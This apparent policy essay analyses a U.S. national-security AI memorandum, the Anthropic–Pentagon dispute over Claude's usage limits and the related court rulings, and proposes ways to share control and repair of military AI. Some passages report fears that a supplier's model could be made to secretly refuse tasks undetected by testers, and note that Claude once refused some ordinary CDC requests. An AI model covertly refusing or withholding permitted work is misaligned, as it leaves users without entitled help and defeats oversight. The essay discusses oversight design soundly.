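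*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once it is in use, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to set the limits. Horowitz approves of holding commanders accountable but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the policy responsibly.

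### When only the maker can find the fault

The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which includes the ability to take corrective action, but it does not specify who must have this ability. If the howitzer drone attacks a harvester and only the drone's manufacturer can retrain the classifier, the Army can take limited corrective action by grounding the drones. It still needs the manufacturer to make them safe to fly during the August harvest.

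The memorandum does not require the company to hand over its training data, diagnose a fault by a deadline or report a fault it discovers itself. Ending the company's contract could make matters worse, because the Army would lose the only people who can repair the drone. A one-year exception would delay that problem, but the drones might stay in service for ten years.

The rule on modifications can also delay an urgent repair. Suppose the maker discovers on a Friday evening that its latest update has doubled the rate at which the drone flags harvesters. The maker cannot send a correction until the government approves it, and the memorandum does not name the official who would do so. Some delay is worthwhile, because hurried repairs can contain mistakes, as the incomplete Patriot repair did. But somebody in the Army should be on duty that evening with the authority to ground the drones.

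The government is also still developing its ability to check a maker's explanation. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a drone with a few dozen trained crews might not qualify.

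### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The best-known dispute over these powers concerns Claude, a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude can carry out tasks without continuous direction. It is not a weapon, but Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the Pentagon could use it for autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out a largely undisputed history of events.

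American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

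Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess military operations. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do".

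Besides its technical objections, Anthropic argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that dropping the two limits would contradict its values. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main argument was about control. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations.

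Michael later said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, his objection was sound, because a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a supplier to approve an exception.

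The evidence about what each side could do in practice was much clearer. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not access, change or shut down that copy, or see what people asked it. The limits on its use were purely contractual. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before approving it.

However, the Pentagon could not correct Claude by itself. Engineers cannot update such a model the way they update ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a replacement. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. An army with a faulty weapon would need the same kind of help, probably much faster.

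### Two designations and two rulings

In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems because of the risk of sabotage by an adversary. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

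On 27 August, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it publicly, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the sabotage law covers covert acts by an adversary, not an open disagreement about a contract. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude and relied instead on its distrust of the company. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible deal the day after the designation, writing, "I think we are very close here". She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

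On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk under the 2018 law. The majority also found no constitutional violation, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

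The rulings concern two different laws, and a company could be a risk under one but not the other, so they conflict less than they first appear to. They are much harder to reconcile on whether the government violated the Constitution. The Washington decision does not bind Lin, whose rulings are appealed to a different court.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

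Both sides used Claude's unpredictability to support their case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. This unpredictability is a reason for the Pentagon to be careful about depending on Claude, but it also supports Anthropic's argument that Claude should not choose targets unsupervised.

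The government also worries about future versions. A company that trains a replacement could secretly make it refuse certain tasks, and testers might not notice until soldiers needed it. Lin replied that many other suppliers could tamper with their software too. She is right, so the Pentagon needs better ways to check all its suppliers, whatever it thinks of Anthropic.

### Who should decide on lawful use

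There is a strong case for letting elected governments and their commanders decide how weapons are used within the law. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to work out which weapons were available for each mission, and a list could change whenever a company was sold. Soldiers might also die because a supplier disapproved of their operation and had forbidden the use of its weapons.

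But a commander who decides whether to use a weapon still needs to know what it can do. If the howitzer drone's maker warns that its classifier does not work at harvest time, the commander still makes the decision, but with information that only the maker may have. The warning also affects what is lawful, because an army that sends the drone over a wheat field anyway may be failing in its duty to take precautions. An army with a contract for "all lawful uses" therefore still needs the maker's advice.

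Restrictions based on technical limits should be treated differently from those based on moral objections. A manufacturer that restricts its product because it considers it unreliable should show the test results and lift the restriction once a better version passes. If the armed force decides to ignore the restriction, a named official should accept the risk in writing, and the manufacturer should not be held responsible for the result. A manufacturer with a moral objection can refuse to sell, but if it sells the weapon without conditions, it should not be able to impose any during a war. If the government knowingly signed a contract with limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, it should keep to them until the contract ends or both sides change it.

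How a government treats objections will also influence what companies tell it. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned the court that the government's actions would discourage open discussion of the technology's risks. Basumallik and colleagues quote the argument in Hegseth's January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not fully behave as people want. A drone maker that reads this and has seen what happened to Anthropic may decide not to share its doubts about harvesters with the government.

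### Ways to share control

The government could reduce the army's dependence on a maker by holding the source code, training data, network parameters and tools itself. If the company objects, an independent third party could hold them and release them if the company went bankrupt or refused to make a repair. The army should also have its own engineers rebuild the software from these materials once a year. Otherwise, it may not discover that an essential file is missing until the company has closed.

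This could work well for a small classifier. It would be far less useful for a model like Claude, because training a replacement takes enormous computing power and specialists few governments employ. For such a model, the army might do better to keep a second supplier's product tested and ready, and NSPM-11 encourages agencies to use several suppliers. The second product would have its own faults, however, and would need its own tests and thresholds.

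The army and the maker could also approve changes jointly. The drone would install new software only if both the maker and the army's test centre had digitally signed it. This would prevent the maker from changing the drone secretly and the army from installing a rushed fix that the maker's engineers considered dangerous.

The army needs to be able to ground the drones or raise their threshold without joint approval as soon as it suspects a fault. It also needs a way to make urgent repairs when the maker refuses to cooperate. If the maker did not respond to a repair request within, say, 48 hours, the army could make the repair itself from the code it held. The official who approved the repaired version would be accountable for it.

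Neither arrangement helps if the maker hides a fault. American car makers must notify the safety regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. A weapon maker could have a similar duty to tell the army, with a deadline of a day or less, because the drones might be flying the next morning. The army would also have to report faults to the maker, since a maker that cannot see how the army uses its product may never hear about the harvester. The army could send the images and match scores to a few of the maker's engineers who have security clearance.

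The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses would be a good place to keep these reports. Arms Control Today notes that the House version of the bill is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, so the repository may not make it into the final law. If it does, Congress should also state that an honest report cannot count towards the "pattern of conduct" that leads to contract termination under NSPM-11.
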